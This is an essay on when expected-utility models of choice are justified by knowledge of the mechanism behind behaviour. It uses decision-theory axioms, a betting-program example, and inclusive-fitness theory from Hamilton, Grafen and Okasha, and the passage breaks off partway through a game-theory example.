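# When expected-utility models of preference are justified by knowledge of what produces the behaviour

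## What an expected-utility model claims, and what a known mechanism could add

An expected-utility model describes choices among risky options. It gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, then ranks the options by the average of their outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. Economists apply such models to shoppers, investors and buyers of insurance. Philosophers use them to work out what a rational person would do, or what her choices reveal about her beliefs and desires. Biologists similarly treat an animal as if it were maximizing its inclusive fitness, roughly its effect on its own reproduction and that of its relatives. They can defend this by showing how natural selection would produce animals that behave that way.

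Economists and philosophers have no comparable account of where human preferences come from. Someone who writes a utility function for a household usually knows some of its choices but little about what produced them. How much that matters depends on what the model claims and on what an observer would gain by knowing the generating mechanism, the causal process behind the behaviour.

### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

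Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, works through a small case. A traveller has an appointment to keep. If she walks she will arrive a little late; if she takes the bus she will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Bradley puts the utility of walking at −1, of the bus in heavy traffic at −2 and of the bus in light traffic at 1, and supposes that heavy traffic has a probability of one half. The bus then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which beats −1, so she should take it. For any act A the formula is

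EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A, s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of each state, and u(A, s) is the utility of what A leads to in that state. The same utilities settle other choices too. If heavy traffic has probability p, the bus is worth 1 − 3p, and the traveller should walk as soon as p passes two thirds.

Early utilitarians treated utilities as amounts of pleasure. The more common approach now starts from a person's preferences and derives utilities from them. A person weakly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as worth choosing as B or, on another reading, if she would be willing to choose A when both are available. She is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other, and she strictly prefers A if she weakly prefers A to B but not B to A. She compares lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome is a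 lottery with one entry. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that ranking lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers reproduces her preferences.

Not every set of preferences allows this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which ones do. Textbooks now usually state their result with four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

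- *Completeness*: she weakly prefers A to B, or B to A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she weakly prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if she strictly prefers A to B and B to C, then at some probability p between 0 and 1 she is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- *Independence*: she weakly prefers A to B exactly when she weakly prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every p above 0.

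Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that even the smallest chance of it is never worth taking. Independence rests on the thought that C occurs only when neither A nor B does, so it should not affect how A and B compare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person who satisfies all four axioms has a utility function such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so if u works, a·u + b also works for any positive a. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, "twice as much utility" therefore has no fixed meaning, but ratios between differences in utility do.

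One indifference is enough to fix the utility of one outcome. If a person prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing, we can set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, since the theorem leaves both free. We then vary p until she is indifferent between a sure £40 and a gamble that pays £100 with probability p and otherwise nothing. If that happens at p = 0.6, then u(£40) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Multiplying every utility by 200 and adding 10 would give 10, 130 and 210, but the increase in utility from nothing to £40 would still be one and a half times the increase from £40 to £100.

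We can also use the 0.6 to make predictions that could turn out false. If we halve both chances, she compares a 50% chance of £40 with a 30% chance of £100. By the independence axiom, she must still be indifferent, but many experimental subjects are not indifferent in choices of this kind.

The theorem applies only to people who satisfy the axioms, a limit its users sometimes forget. As *there are no coherence theorems* argues, it does not prove that people who violate the axioms will pursue dominated strategies, meaning plans that are worse by their own preferences than some other available plan.

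### Arriving at the model from the choices, or from the process

An observer can reach an expected-utility model by offering lotteries, finding that the answers satisfy the axioms as far as she has checked, and using the theorem to derive the utilities. Or she can study the process behind the choices and show that it must produce behaviour that fits the axioms, even in situations nobody has observed yet. Biologists who derive fitness-maximizing behaviour from natural selection do something like the second.

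Suppose a gambler and a betting program each hold £100, and each refuses a bet on a fair coin that pays £50 on heads and loses £40 on tails. Both have a long record of other bets, all offered at a wealth of £100, in which they chose as if the utility of a final sum of money were its logarithm. The record is our only evidence about the gambler, but somebody has also read the program's code. When two outcomes are equally likely, the program multiplies the two possible final sums, takes the square root, and accepts the bet only if the result is more than it already holds. The coin bet gives 150 × 60 = 9,000, whose square root is about 94.9, so the program refuses.

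The code contains no utilities or logarithms, but we can prove from it that the program chooses exactly as a maximizer of expected logarithmic utility would, because the root of a product is a geometric mean and the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. Expected utility is therefore an as-if model here. Such a model describes behaviour as maximization without claiming that the agent computes the quantity being maximized.

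The example also illustrates a gap that Thoma points out. A representation theorem shows that an agent *can* be represented as maximizing expected utility, but she may also be representable in other ways. Maximizing the geometric mean of money leads to the same choices as maximizing the expected logarithm of money, so an observer could not tell from any record of choices, however long, which calculation the agent was performing.

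### The chosen act gets 1, every other act gets 0

A utility function can also be so easy to fit that the fit tells us nothing about the agent. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, on the forum LessWrong, Sotala (2010) granted that one could in principle model a person with an enormously complicated utility function, but doubted that this was the most useful of the many possible models. A participant called timtyler replied that the function need not be complicated. His construction starts with any working model M of the agent. At each moment it lists the acts open to the agent, runs M to see which one the agent will perform, assigns that act a utility of 1 and every other act 0, and then performs the act with the highest utility. The resulting model behaves just as M does, and it maximizes utility.

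For timtyler this was a virtue. If the framework can represent any computable agent, people and machines can be compared in a common form, and general theorems apply to both. Others in the thread were unconvinced. One replied that utilities belong to outcomes and that an act rarely forces a single outcome. Another doubted that the wrapped agent satisfied the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in any meaningful way. The strongest objection was that the construction predicts nothing, because an observer has to know which act the agent will perform before she can say which act has utility 1. When someone complained that putting the label "utility" on whatever gets optimized adds no content, timtyler answered that the label was terminology and was not supposed to add any.

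That is a fair defence of the notation, but it doesn't justify the wrapped version as a model, because everything it can predict was already in M. Wrapping also adds little to the promised comparisons between agents. Every wrapped agent scores 1, the maximum, at every moment, so finding out how two of them differ still requires comparing the models inside.

Requiring utilities to attach to outcomes does not rule out any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above all others, and a whole history is a kind of outcome. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this and proposes testing whether the utility model predicts the behaviour with less computation, or describes it more briefly, than a mechanical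 model would. If a robot only twitches, a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it perfectly. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and then assigns a utility of 1 to the actual ones is far longer and no more accurate. The utility model does better for a chess program. A person could calculate the program's next move by hand from the source code, but in most situations she would do better to ask what she would play if she were trying to win.

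Fernandez admits that his test's answer depends partly on who applies it. A commenter objected that people who know little about computers may best predict a laptop's behaviour by attributing goals to it. Still, the chess case illustrates that complete knowledge of a mechanism need not make a utility model redundant, because the model may remain the quickest way to make a prediction.

### What has to stay fixed

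The 1-and-0 construction works because it lets the description of an outcome vary with the choice. If a person picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, no assignment of one utility to each drink can reproduce those choices. But an observer can remove the cycle by splitting "tea" into "tea when the alternative is coffee" and "tea when the alternative is juice" and giving the two different utilities. Thoma reviews several rules meant to prevent this. John Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would separate them when they differ in some quality the agent cares about, provided that "caring" means more than having preferences over those outcomes. James Dreier would separate them when the agent actually has a strict preference between them in some circumstances.

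These rules differ in how much they help someone predict what a particular person will do. Broome's rule presupposes a view of which preferences are irrational, and the person may not share it. Dreier's uses only the preferences that the observer was trying to organize. Pettit's requires independent knowledge of what the person responds to, which a study of the mechanism might provide but a list of choices does not. Decision theory can't supply that knowledge itself. As *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues, the standard theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it can't determine whether that description is legitimate.

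Utilities must also stay the same between the time an observer measures them and the time she uses them. Sotala quotes Van Gelder's 1995 complaint that models in this family treat utilities as static and don't explain well how or why they change. If utilities can change without restriction, any new choice can be explained by saying that they changed.

Both requirements apply to the gambler. Her record fits a utility equal to the logarithm of her final wealth. It fits equally well if she cares only about gains and losses and assigns a change of x pounds the logarithm of 100 + x, because the two utilities are equal when her wealth is £100. They predict different choices if her wealth grows to £400 and she is offered the coin bet again. The possible final sums are then £450 and £360, with a geometric mean of about £402.5, so she will accept if her utilities attach to final wealth. If they attach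 to gains and losses, she will refuse as before.

### What knowledge of the mechanism could supply

The program multiplies final sums, so it will take the bet at £400, and an observer can know this without having seen it bet at that level. A prediction for new circumstances is probably the most valuable thing a known mechanism can offer, and here it comes from knowing what the process responds to.

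The code also reveals the maximand, the quantity the agent acts as if it is maximizing, independently of the agent's choices. The model can therefore turn out to be wrong. If the only evidence for what someone maximizes is what she chose, we can always revise her utilities to accommodate a choice that doesn't fit the model. A biologist who has counted an animal's surviving young can't do this, because the animal either had more of them than it would have had by behaving differently, or it did not.

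Knowing the mechanism can also show under what conditions the model holds. Suppose the program rounds each geometric mean to the nearest pound before comparing them. Two bets with means of £94.60 and £95.40 both round to £95, so the program is indifferent between them. If each bet is mixed half and half with a sure £100, the means become about £97.26 and £97.67, which round to £97 and £98. The program now strictly prefers the second, which violates independence. Someone who had read the code could predict where such violations would occur and that they would be small, whereas someone who had only the record might mistake the first one for noise or a change of taste.

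A mechanism can also count against the model. If the code had contained a rule such as "refuse every third bet", the old record might still have fitted a logarithm for a while by luck, but reading the code would have been a reason to stop using the model.

### Predicting, explaining, inferring values, advising

Grounds for using an expected-utility model can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. A commenter on Sotala's post asked whether he objected to utility functions as models of human behaviour or of human values. He answered that he mainly meant values, though he also doubted that utility functions were good models of behaviour.

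Prediction is the least demanding use of an expected-utility model. Another participant defended microeconomics by arguing that a very simple picture of people pursuing their interests predicts quite well how buyers and sellers respond to prices. A shopkeeper can use such a model to predict next month's sales without a theory of the customer's brain, so long as next month resembles the last one. The model becomes unreliable when conditions change, as with the gambler at £400.

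Explanation is harder, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. The behaviouristic interpretation treats utilities and preferences as mere summaries of choices, while the mentalistic interpretation treats them as real mental states that help to cause choices. Bradley argues that if preferring A is just being disposed to choose A, then citing the preference can neither explain nor justify the choice. He does not object to the milder view that people *learn* about preferences from choices. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also favours the mentalistic reading for descriptive purposes. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want everyday psychological explanations should read preferences behaviourally, but Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the recent philosophical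 defences of that reading. The betting program doesn't fit either interpretation well, because it has no mental states to speak of, yet its rule explains why it accepts a bet at £400 that it refused at £100. A known mechanism may therefore support an explanation without resolving any question about minds.

An observer needs further assumptions to infer what somebody values. According to Thoma, the person's choices must mostly reflect her preferences, those preferences must mostly obey the axioms, and the utilities derived from the theorem must correspond to her actual desires. Even perfect data on choices can't establish the last assumption. The gambler's logarithmic utility function might measure how much she wants each further pound. It might equally result from her father's rule about never risking too large a share of her money, which she follows without caring much how much she ends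 up with.

If utilities merely represent preferences, the advice "maximize your expected utility" is useless, because a person who obeys the axioms is already doing so and one who violates them has no utility function to maximize. Thoma notes that those who hold this view usually change the advice to "have preferences that satisfy the axioms". If utility is strength of desire, the original advice makes sense, provided that people can tell how strong their desires are. Okasha nevertheless thinks that normative uses require the behaviouristic reading. Knowledge of the mechanism contributes less to advice than to the other uses. The owner of the betting program can read in the code exactly why it turned down the coin bet, but he still has to decide whether he wants his money managed that way.

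## How natural selection leads organisms to act as if maximizing inclusive fitness

Biologists can study natural selection separately from any animal's choices, much as the owner of the betting program can read its code. They can then derive how the animal should choose. If an animal's behaviour never affected its neighbours, the obvious quantity for it to maximize would be its own expected number of offspring. Many social animals don't maximize that. Each evening some workers of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* seal their nest from the outside and spend the night in the cold, which kills them. Birch, reviewing Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), remarks that it is hard not to describe these ants as sacrificing themselves for their sisters. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton made that description precise.

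### Offspring, weighted by relatedness

Suppose an act costs the actor c offspring and gives a relative b extra offspring. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a gene for the act if

rb > c

where r is relatedness, a measure of how much more likely than chance the two individuals are to share genes. Without inbreeding it is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Hamilton pictured a sibling's genes as a mixture, half of them copies of the actor's and half a random draw from the population. When the sibling has an extra offspring, a gene that the actor carries therefore gains half as much ground on its rivals as it would if the actor had the offspring itself.

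If an act leaves the actor with 1 fewer offspring and a full sibling with 3 more, its score is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and a gene for it spreads. If the same help went to a cousin, the score would be 0.125 × 3 − 1 = −0.625, and the gene would decline. According to a well-known story, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the gain equals the loss of his own life.

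We can score an act in this way however many relatives it affects. Let individual 1 be the actor, let a_i be the change that the act makes to individual i's expected number of offspring, and let r_i be the actor's relatedness to i, with r_1 = 1. The inclusive fitness of the act is then

Σ r_i a_i

If the act that helps the sibling also cost a cousin 2 offspring, its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

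The sum includes only effects that the actor causes. Suppose two sisters each perform the act for the other. Each ends up with 2 more offspring than she would otherwise have had, but each act still scores 0.5, because the 3 offspring that a sister gains count towards the inclusive fitness of the one who helped her. Biologists can also count all the offspring an individual has, including those it owes to others' help, which they call neighbour-modulated fitness. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that the two methods usually predict the same response to selection, but that an individual can in principle control only its inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is therefore the better candidate for what an individual could act as if it were maximizing.

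Mixing the two methods leads to errors. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes species in which young adults delay breeding to help their relatives, and may later receive help themselves. Because other individuals provide this later help, adding it to the benefits of having helped counts the same offspring twice and overestimates how readily helping will evolve.

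Biologists still disagree about how much received help inclusive fitness should leave out. Fromhage and Jennions imagined a species whose members breed in pairs, in which one member must help for the other to produce any young. The first member chooses a role and the second has to take the other. If a pair produces 2 offspring and we ignore every offspring that depended on help, breeding scores 0 and helping scores 2r, so all should prefer to help. Fromhage and Jennions considered this absurd and proposed replacing inclusive fitness with a measure that adds back the help an individual receives. Wild and West reply that the result comes from a misreading of Hamilton. He removed only the effects of differences between an individual's social surroundings and the population average, and in this species a breeder always has a helper. If we therefore count the offspring produced with that help,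 breeding scores 2 and helping scores 2r, so breeding is better unless the two are genetically identical.

### The Price equation

Hamilton's rule is a condition for a gene to spread. Hamilton made the further claim that organisms will come to act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness, but many theorists did not find his derivation rigorous. The biologist Alan Grafen tried to supply a rigorous one in a series of papers he called the formal Darwinism project. He described gene-frequency change in one set of equations, defined maximization in another, and proved theorems connecting them.

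For gene-frequency change he used an equation that George Price published in 1970. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, derives it from scratch. Let p_i be the frequency of some gene within individual i, which in a species with two copies of each gene is 0, 1/2 or 1. Let w_i be the number of i's gametes (eggs or sperm) that end up in the next generation. If gametes carry the gene at the same frequency as their parent, its frequency in the next generation is Σ p_i w_i / Σ w_i. Subtracting its present average, p̄, gives the change:

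Δp = Σ (p_i − p̄) w_i / Σ w_i = Cov(p_i, w_i / w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of the w_i, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the gene tend to leave more gametes than average. The full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their gametes. When each copy of a gene has an equal chance of getting into a gamete, that term is zero on average.

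Suppose that, of four asexual organisms, the two with the gene leave 3 offspring each and the two without it leave 1 each. The gene's frequency rises from 1/2 to 6/8, a change of 0.25. The covariance between having the gene and number of offspring is 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and dividing this by the mean of 2 offspring also gives 0.25.

The equation holds for any gene, and also for any weighted sum of gene frequencies, so it covers traits that depend on many genes. But it doesn't imply that organisms will maximize w_i, as Grafen (2002) explains in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*. The equation is applied after everyone has reproduced, and it doesn't distinguish the offspring an individual has because of its own behaviour from those it has because of its neighbours' behaviour. An individual that gained 1 offspring by leaving its siblings with 3 fewer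 would have a higher w_i, but would reduce the w_i of relatives likely to carry the same genes.

Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, deals with this by regrouping the effects. In a simplified version, where every individual has the same number of gene copies, write b_ij for the effect of i's behaviour on j's successful gametes, and assume that such effects add up, so that w_j = 1 + Σ_i b_ij. If N is the number of individuals, Price's equation becomes

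w̄ Δp = (1/N) Σ_j (p_j − p̄) Σ_i b_ij

This adds up everything that happens to each recipient j. We can equally well add up everything that each actor i causes:

w̄ Δp = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j (p_j − p̄) b_ij

Now relatedness comes in. If i carries more of the gene than average, then on Hamilton's picture its relative j should exceed the average by a fraction r_ij of i's own excess. Replacing p_j − p̄ with r_ij (p_i − p̄) gives

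w̄ Δp = Cov(p_i, Σ_j r_ij b_ij)

The second quantity in the covariance is the inclusive fitness effect of i's behaviour. A gene therefore spreads when its carriers' behaviour tends to have a higher inclusive fitness effect than other individuals' behaviour.

The replacement leaves an error, which Grafen calls the Hamilton residual, and the argument works only if the residual is zero or small. Relatednesses calculated from family trees make it zero on average if selection is weak. An investigator who knew everybody's genes and all the effects could instead choose relatednesses that make it exactly zero, except in some unusual cases. Grafen warns against reading too much into such measured values, because chance events unrelated to genetic similarity can affect them. For example, the measured relatedness could change if food happened to be scarce around some recipients, so that a gift of food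 helped them more.

### Defining "acting as if maximizing"

The other half of Grafen's argument is an optimization program, which is simply a precise statement of a maximization problem:

choose φ to maximize f(φ), subject to φ ∈ Φ

In this case φ is an organism's phenotype, its body and behaviour, and Φ is the set of phenotypes open to it given its physiology, the laws of physics and the information it can get. The function f is the proposed measure of fitness. An organism acts as if maximizing f if no other phenotype in Φ would give it a higher value of f. Grafen then asks when organisms solve this problem, since writing it down does not imply that any of them do.

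Many mathematical geneticists had understood fitness maximization as the claim that a population's mean fitness never falls. This is true only in special cases, and Grafen argues that field biologists never meant it. Mean fitness is a property of a population and depends on how common each genotype is, whereas a biologist who calls an eye well designed is comparing it with other eyes the same animal might have had.

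A solution can look like sophisticated decision-making. In one of Grafen's examples, an animal can eat or hide. Hiding is worth 0.9. Eating is worth 1.05 if a predator is far away, but only 0.84 if it is near, since the animal then has a one in five chance of being eaten. Eating is better on average unless the chance that the predator is near exceeds about 71%. Suppose the animal can hear whether the reeds are rustling loudly or quietly, and the predator is near in 80% of cases when the rustling is loud and 10% when it is quiet. The best phenotype hides at a loud rustle and eats at a quiet one. An animal with that phenotype behaves as if it knew the probabilities and updated them correctly, though it may have only a reflex.

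### From selection to maximization, and back

To connect the two halves, Grafen defines two ways in which selection can be at rest. There is no *scope* for selection if no gene that anyone in the population could be carrying has any tendency to change in frequency. There is no *potential* for selection if no alternative phenotype in Φ would spread were it to appear. His 2006 paper proves four results about a program whose maximand is inclusive fitness:

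- If every individual solves the program, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
- If all individuals score equally but could do better, there is no scope for selection but there is potential.
- If individuals score differently, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with the score.
- If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual solves the program.

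The second result applies, for example, to a population in which nobody helps a sibling, although helping would leave the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the sibling with 3 more. Everybody scores 0 and no gene changes in frequency, but a mutant that helped would score 0.5, so its gene would spread. While helpers and non-helpers coexist, the third result applies, and the gene for helping becomes more common because its carriers score higher.

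The fourth result is the important one for justifying an as-if model, because it starts from facts about genes and ends with individuals who behave as maximizers. Grafen's 2008 paper proves a version for animals that do not affect one another. Suppose first that one individual left more gametes than the rest. A gene that she alone carried would then have a positive covariance with reproductive success and would increase. If there is no scope for selection this can't happen, so everybody must be leaving the same number. Now give one individual, in a population of n, some other phenotype from Φ, and suppose it changes her number of successful gametes by δ. For a gene that only she carries, the covariance is

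((n − 1)/n²) δ

If there is no potential for selection, this can't be positive, so δ can't be positive either, which means no phenotype available to her would do better than the one she has. The proof for social animals has the same structure, with inclusive fitness in place of her own gametes.

Grafen admits that these results may look like truisms to anyone who already thinks of selection in terms of design. They are valuable because they derive that way of thinking instead of assuming it, so each assumption the derivation needs is explicit.

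### What the proof requires

The 2006 proof assumes that the effects of different individuals' actions add up and that there is no frequency dependence, meaning that the payoff of an act doesn't depend on how common the act is. Both conditions often fail in nature. The proof also assumes that generations don't overlap and that actors control what they do to others, so that a gift has the same effect whatever the recipient's capacity to use it.

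A less familiar assumption is that all individuals face the same problems when we average over everything that might happen to them. Lightning may strike one animal and miss another, as long as both had the same chance of being struck. Grafen uses an example from social insects to show how easily the assumption can fail. A lone female can raise two daughters, or she can help her sister raise four instead of two. In ants, bees and wasps, full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75, so the net benefit of helping is 0.75 × 2 − 2 = −0.5. But if the daughters build a nest together, and four succeed 60% of the time while two succeed only 10% of the time, we can count successful nests instead. She then gives up 0.1 and gains 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.1), a net benefit of 0.275. A third or fourth daughter is worth more than a first or second, so a female's problem depends on how many daughters her sister already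 has.

Even when the assumptions hold, the results do not guarantee that a population will reach the best phenotype. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while those with two copies suffer from anaemia. The gene can settle at a stable frequency, but some people will always lack the best phenotype, because parents with one copy each keep having children with two copies or none. This case is consistent with the fourth result only because the result's premise is false here. There is still potential for selection, since a new gene that gave all its carriers the protected phenotype would spread.

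How much the project justifies is therefore a matter of judgement. Okasha concludes in his 2018 book that theory does not justify a general claim that selection maximizes fitness, and that biologists who explain traits as adaptations must ultimately defend the practice with evidence. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that the claim is technically difficult to establish in a fully general model, but defend inclusive fitness as a framework that students of social behaviour could hardly do without. Both positions imply that a biologist who models a particular species as maximizing inclusive fitness has to check whether the assumptions roughly hold for it. She can find those assumptions in Grafen's proof, but nobody can give an economist a similar list for a household.

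### Maximization as a pattern of choices

In *Inclusive Fitness Maximization*, Okasha, Weymark and Bossert (2013) suppose that an animal maximizes inclusive fitness and use a representation theorem to show what an observer would see in its choices.

They treat an action as a list of payoffs (a_1, …, a_n), where a_i is again the change in individual i's expected number of offspring. The animal "prefers" one action to another if it would choose it from the pair, and is indifferent if it might choose either. The relatednesses are fixed. Their main theorem has three axioms:

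- *Ordering*: the animal can compare any two actions, and its preferences are transitive.
- *Focal Individual Monotonicity*: if two actions differ only in that one gives the animal itself more offspring, it prefers that one.
- *Haldane*: the animal is indifferent if it loses x offspring and a relative of relatedness r gains x/r. If r is zero, it is indifferent to changes in the other individual's payoff.

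An animal satisfies all three if and only if its choices maximize inclusive fitness.

For example, suppose an animal chooses between two actions that affect itself, a full sister and a cousin, in that order. Action A has payoffs (−1, 3, 0) and action B has payoffs (0, −1, 6). By the Haldane axiom, the animal is indifferent between A and an action that replaces the sister's 3 offspring with 1.5 for the animal itself, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0). The same axiom lets us exchange the cousin's 6 offspring in B for 0.75 of the animal's own, and then restore the sister's lost offspring by taking 0.5 from the animal, which leaves (0.25, 0, 0). The two simplified actions differ only in what the animal gets for itself, so it prefers the first by Focal Individual Monotonicity, and by transitivity it prefers A to B. The animal's payoffs in the simplified actions, 0.5 and 0.25, are the inclusive fitnesses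 of A and B. The general proof also removes the differences one relative at a time.

Most of the biological content comes from the Haldane axiom, since the other two would hold equally well for an animal that cared only about its own offspring. But the Haldane axiom does not already contain the conclusion. As Okasha and colleagues point out, it covers only trades between the animal and one other individual, while inclusive fitness ranks every possible action, including those that benefit a sister at a cousin's expense.

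Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee that some utility function fits the choices, and the observer then has to find it from them. In this theorem, the payoffs and relatednesses fix the function in advance, so the observer can't adjust it to fit an unexpected choice. An animal that violates one of this theorem's axioms isn't maximizing inclusive fitness. Okasha and colleagues suggest testing animals this way because choices are easier to observe than their consequences for inclusive fitness. An experimenter would still need to know the payoffs of the actions she offered well enough to tell whether one dominated the other or whether a trade was at the right rate.

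### Animals that know only who is closer kin

To satisfy the Haldane axiom exactly, an animal must respond to its precise relatedness to every individual it affects. Few animals are likely to manage this, though many can tell closer kin from more distant kin. Okasha and colleagues therefore define a *quasi-inclusive* fitness maximizer, which maximizes Σ β_i a_i. The weights β_i need not equal the relatednesses, but they have to come in the same order, with equal weights for equally related individuals. The theorem for these animals has five axioms. Ordering is the same as before, and the others are:

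- *Continuity*: small changes in payoffs do not lead to abrupt changes in preference.
- *Payoff Dominance*: the animal prefers an action that gives every individual more offspring.
- *Baseline Independence*: adding the same payoffs to both of two actions never changes which one the animal prefers, so earlier gains and losses don't affect its choice.
- *Nepotism*: the animal prefers to move a given number of offspring from a more distant relative to a closer one, and is indifferent if the two are equally related to it.

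The first four axioms imply that the animal compares actions by some weighted sum of payoffs, and the fifth, Nepotism, puts the weights in the right order.

Such an animal can make mistakes. Suppose it gives itself a weight of 1, a full sister 0.4 and a cousin 0.2. It correctly gives up 1 offspring so that its sister can have 3 more, since 0.4 × 3 exceeds 1. But it refuses to give up 1 so that she can have 2.2 more, although the act has an inclusive fitness of 0.1. It will also give up 1 so that a cousin can have 6 more, although that act has an inclusive fitness of −0.25.

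Okasha and colleagues think that selection could more easily produce animals that satisfy these axioms, which might serve as rules of thumb that spare the animal any calculation. This is plausible, but they do not model the evolution of such rules. Grafen's results suggest that one would need to find out whether the animal could have better weights. If it could, genes for them should spread, because an animal with the wrong weights scores lower than one with the right weights. If the animal can't obtain the information that better weights require, those weights lie outside Φ, and an imperfect rule may be the best phenotype it could have.

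### How the two results fit together

The representation theorem applies to anything that satisfies the three axioms, including a robot built to do so, because it assumes nothing about genes or selection. Only population genetics gives a reason to expect a living animal to satisfy the axioms. If Grafen's assumptions hold and selection is at rest in both his senses, the animal acts as if it were maximizing inclusive fitness, and we can then use the theorem to work out what its choices between particular actions should look like.

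The theorem and Grafen's results don't fit together perfectly, because the theorem covers an animal's preferences between all possible pairs of actions, while Grafen's results concern its average success in the situations its population actually meets. As Grafen notes, two strategies that differ only in decisions that never arise do equally well. Selection therefore gives no direct reason to expect consistent choices in a laboratory test unlike anything in the animal's natural life. An experimenter who found inconsistent choices in such a test would learn something about the animal's rules of thumb, but would not refute the claim that it maximizes inclusive fitness in its natural environment.

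The theorem also doesn't address gambles, because its payoffs are expected numbers of offspring, which are averaged over chances before the axioms apply. An action that certainly gives a sister 3 offspring and one that gives her a 50% chance of 6 have the same payoff list, so the theorem treats them as a single action. Baseline Independence resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, but it concerns adding payoffs to two actions, whereas theirs concerns mixing two lotteries with a third. A biologist who wants to show that animals maximize *expected* utility needs a separate argument about how selection treats risk.

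### Unity of purpose

Our assumption that a single set of relatednesses applies to the whole animal is only approximately true, because different parts of the genome pass to offspring in different ways (Grafen 2006). A woman's relatedness to her full sister is 1/2 for most of her genes, 3/4 for genes on the X chromosome, and 1 for mitochondrial genes, which both sisters inherit from their mother. Suppose she could give up 1 expected child so that her sister would have 1.5 more. With the sister's gain weighted by relatedness, the net effect is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 for most of her genes, 0.125 for the X-linked genes and 0.5 for the mitochondrial genes. Selection on the three groups of genes would therefore push her behaviour in different directions.

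Okasha holds that we should treat an organism as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose. By his definition, which Wilson quotes in another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the organism's traits must have evolved "because of their contributions to a single overall goal", namely its fitness. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from producing pollen. Those genes pass to the next generation through seeds, so the loss of pollen reduces the plant's reproduction without reducing their transmission. We can explain the plant's failure to produce pollen by the advantage to the mitochondrial genes, but not as something that serves the plant's own reproduction.

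Wilson objects that almost no organism would qualify as an agent if one conflicting trait were enough to destroy unity, and that we treat people as agents despite much inner conflict. He suggests that unity comes in degrees, which makes it harder to say when a biologist has to switch from the organism's goals to those of its genes. Grafen's treatment offers a partial answer. Ordinary chromosomes carry far more genes than the X chromosome or the mitochondria, and complex adaptations need many genes working together, so he expects the organism's behaviour mostly to follow the interests those genes share. That expectation is weaker for a trait like pollen production, where a few genes can have a large effect.

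Unity may not be sufficient either. Birch points out that the parts of a watch all contribute to one purpose, yet nobody treats the watch as an agent. He argues that organisms also have flexible behaviour, which makes it reasonable to think of them as facing options that are better or worse for them. This matters when giving an animal a utility function, since a preference is a comparison between things the animal might do.

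Okasha also distinguishes treating organisms as agents, which he considers often legitimate, from treating natural selection itself as an agent, which he considers a frequent source of confusion. People do the latter when they describe selection as choosing or striving for the best design. Selection has no goal, and it reliably maximizes a quantity only under restrictive assumptions. Grafen's results are consistent with this distinction, because the maximizer in his optimization program is always an individual organism. Each animal in a population may be doing as well as it can, given what the others are doing, while the population's mean fitness falls.

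## When inclusive fitness is not what organisms act as if maximizing

Grafen's proof assumes that the effects of different individuals' actions add up, so an animal's help does its neighbour the same amount of good whatever the neighbour is doing. In nature, the effects of helping are often non-additive. Two hunters may kill prey that neither could catch alone, and a second sentry may add little to the safety that one already provides. When payoffs are non-additive, selection can favour a gene for helping when helpers are common and oppose it when they are rare, or the reverse. An animal that maximized inclusive fitness might then choose the behaviour that selection was removing from the population.

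### A game between relatives

Suppose animals meet in pairs, and each either helps its partner or doesn't. Helping costs the helper 1.5 offspring and gives the partner 2. If both help, each gains a further 0.6. An animal's own payoffs are:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Animal helps | 2 − 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Animal does not help | 2 | 0 |

The population is very large, and each animal inherits its behaviour unchanged from a single parent. Partners have a relatedness of 0.5, which here means that a helper's chance of having a helper for a partner is 0.5 higher than a non-helper's. If a share p of the population helps, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5p for a helper and 0.5p for a non-helper.

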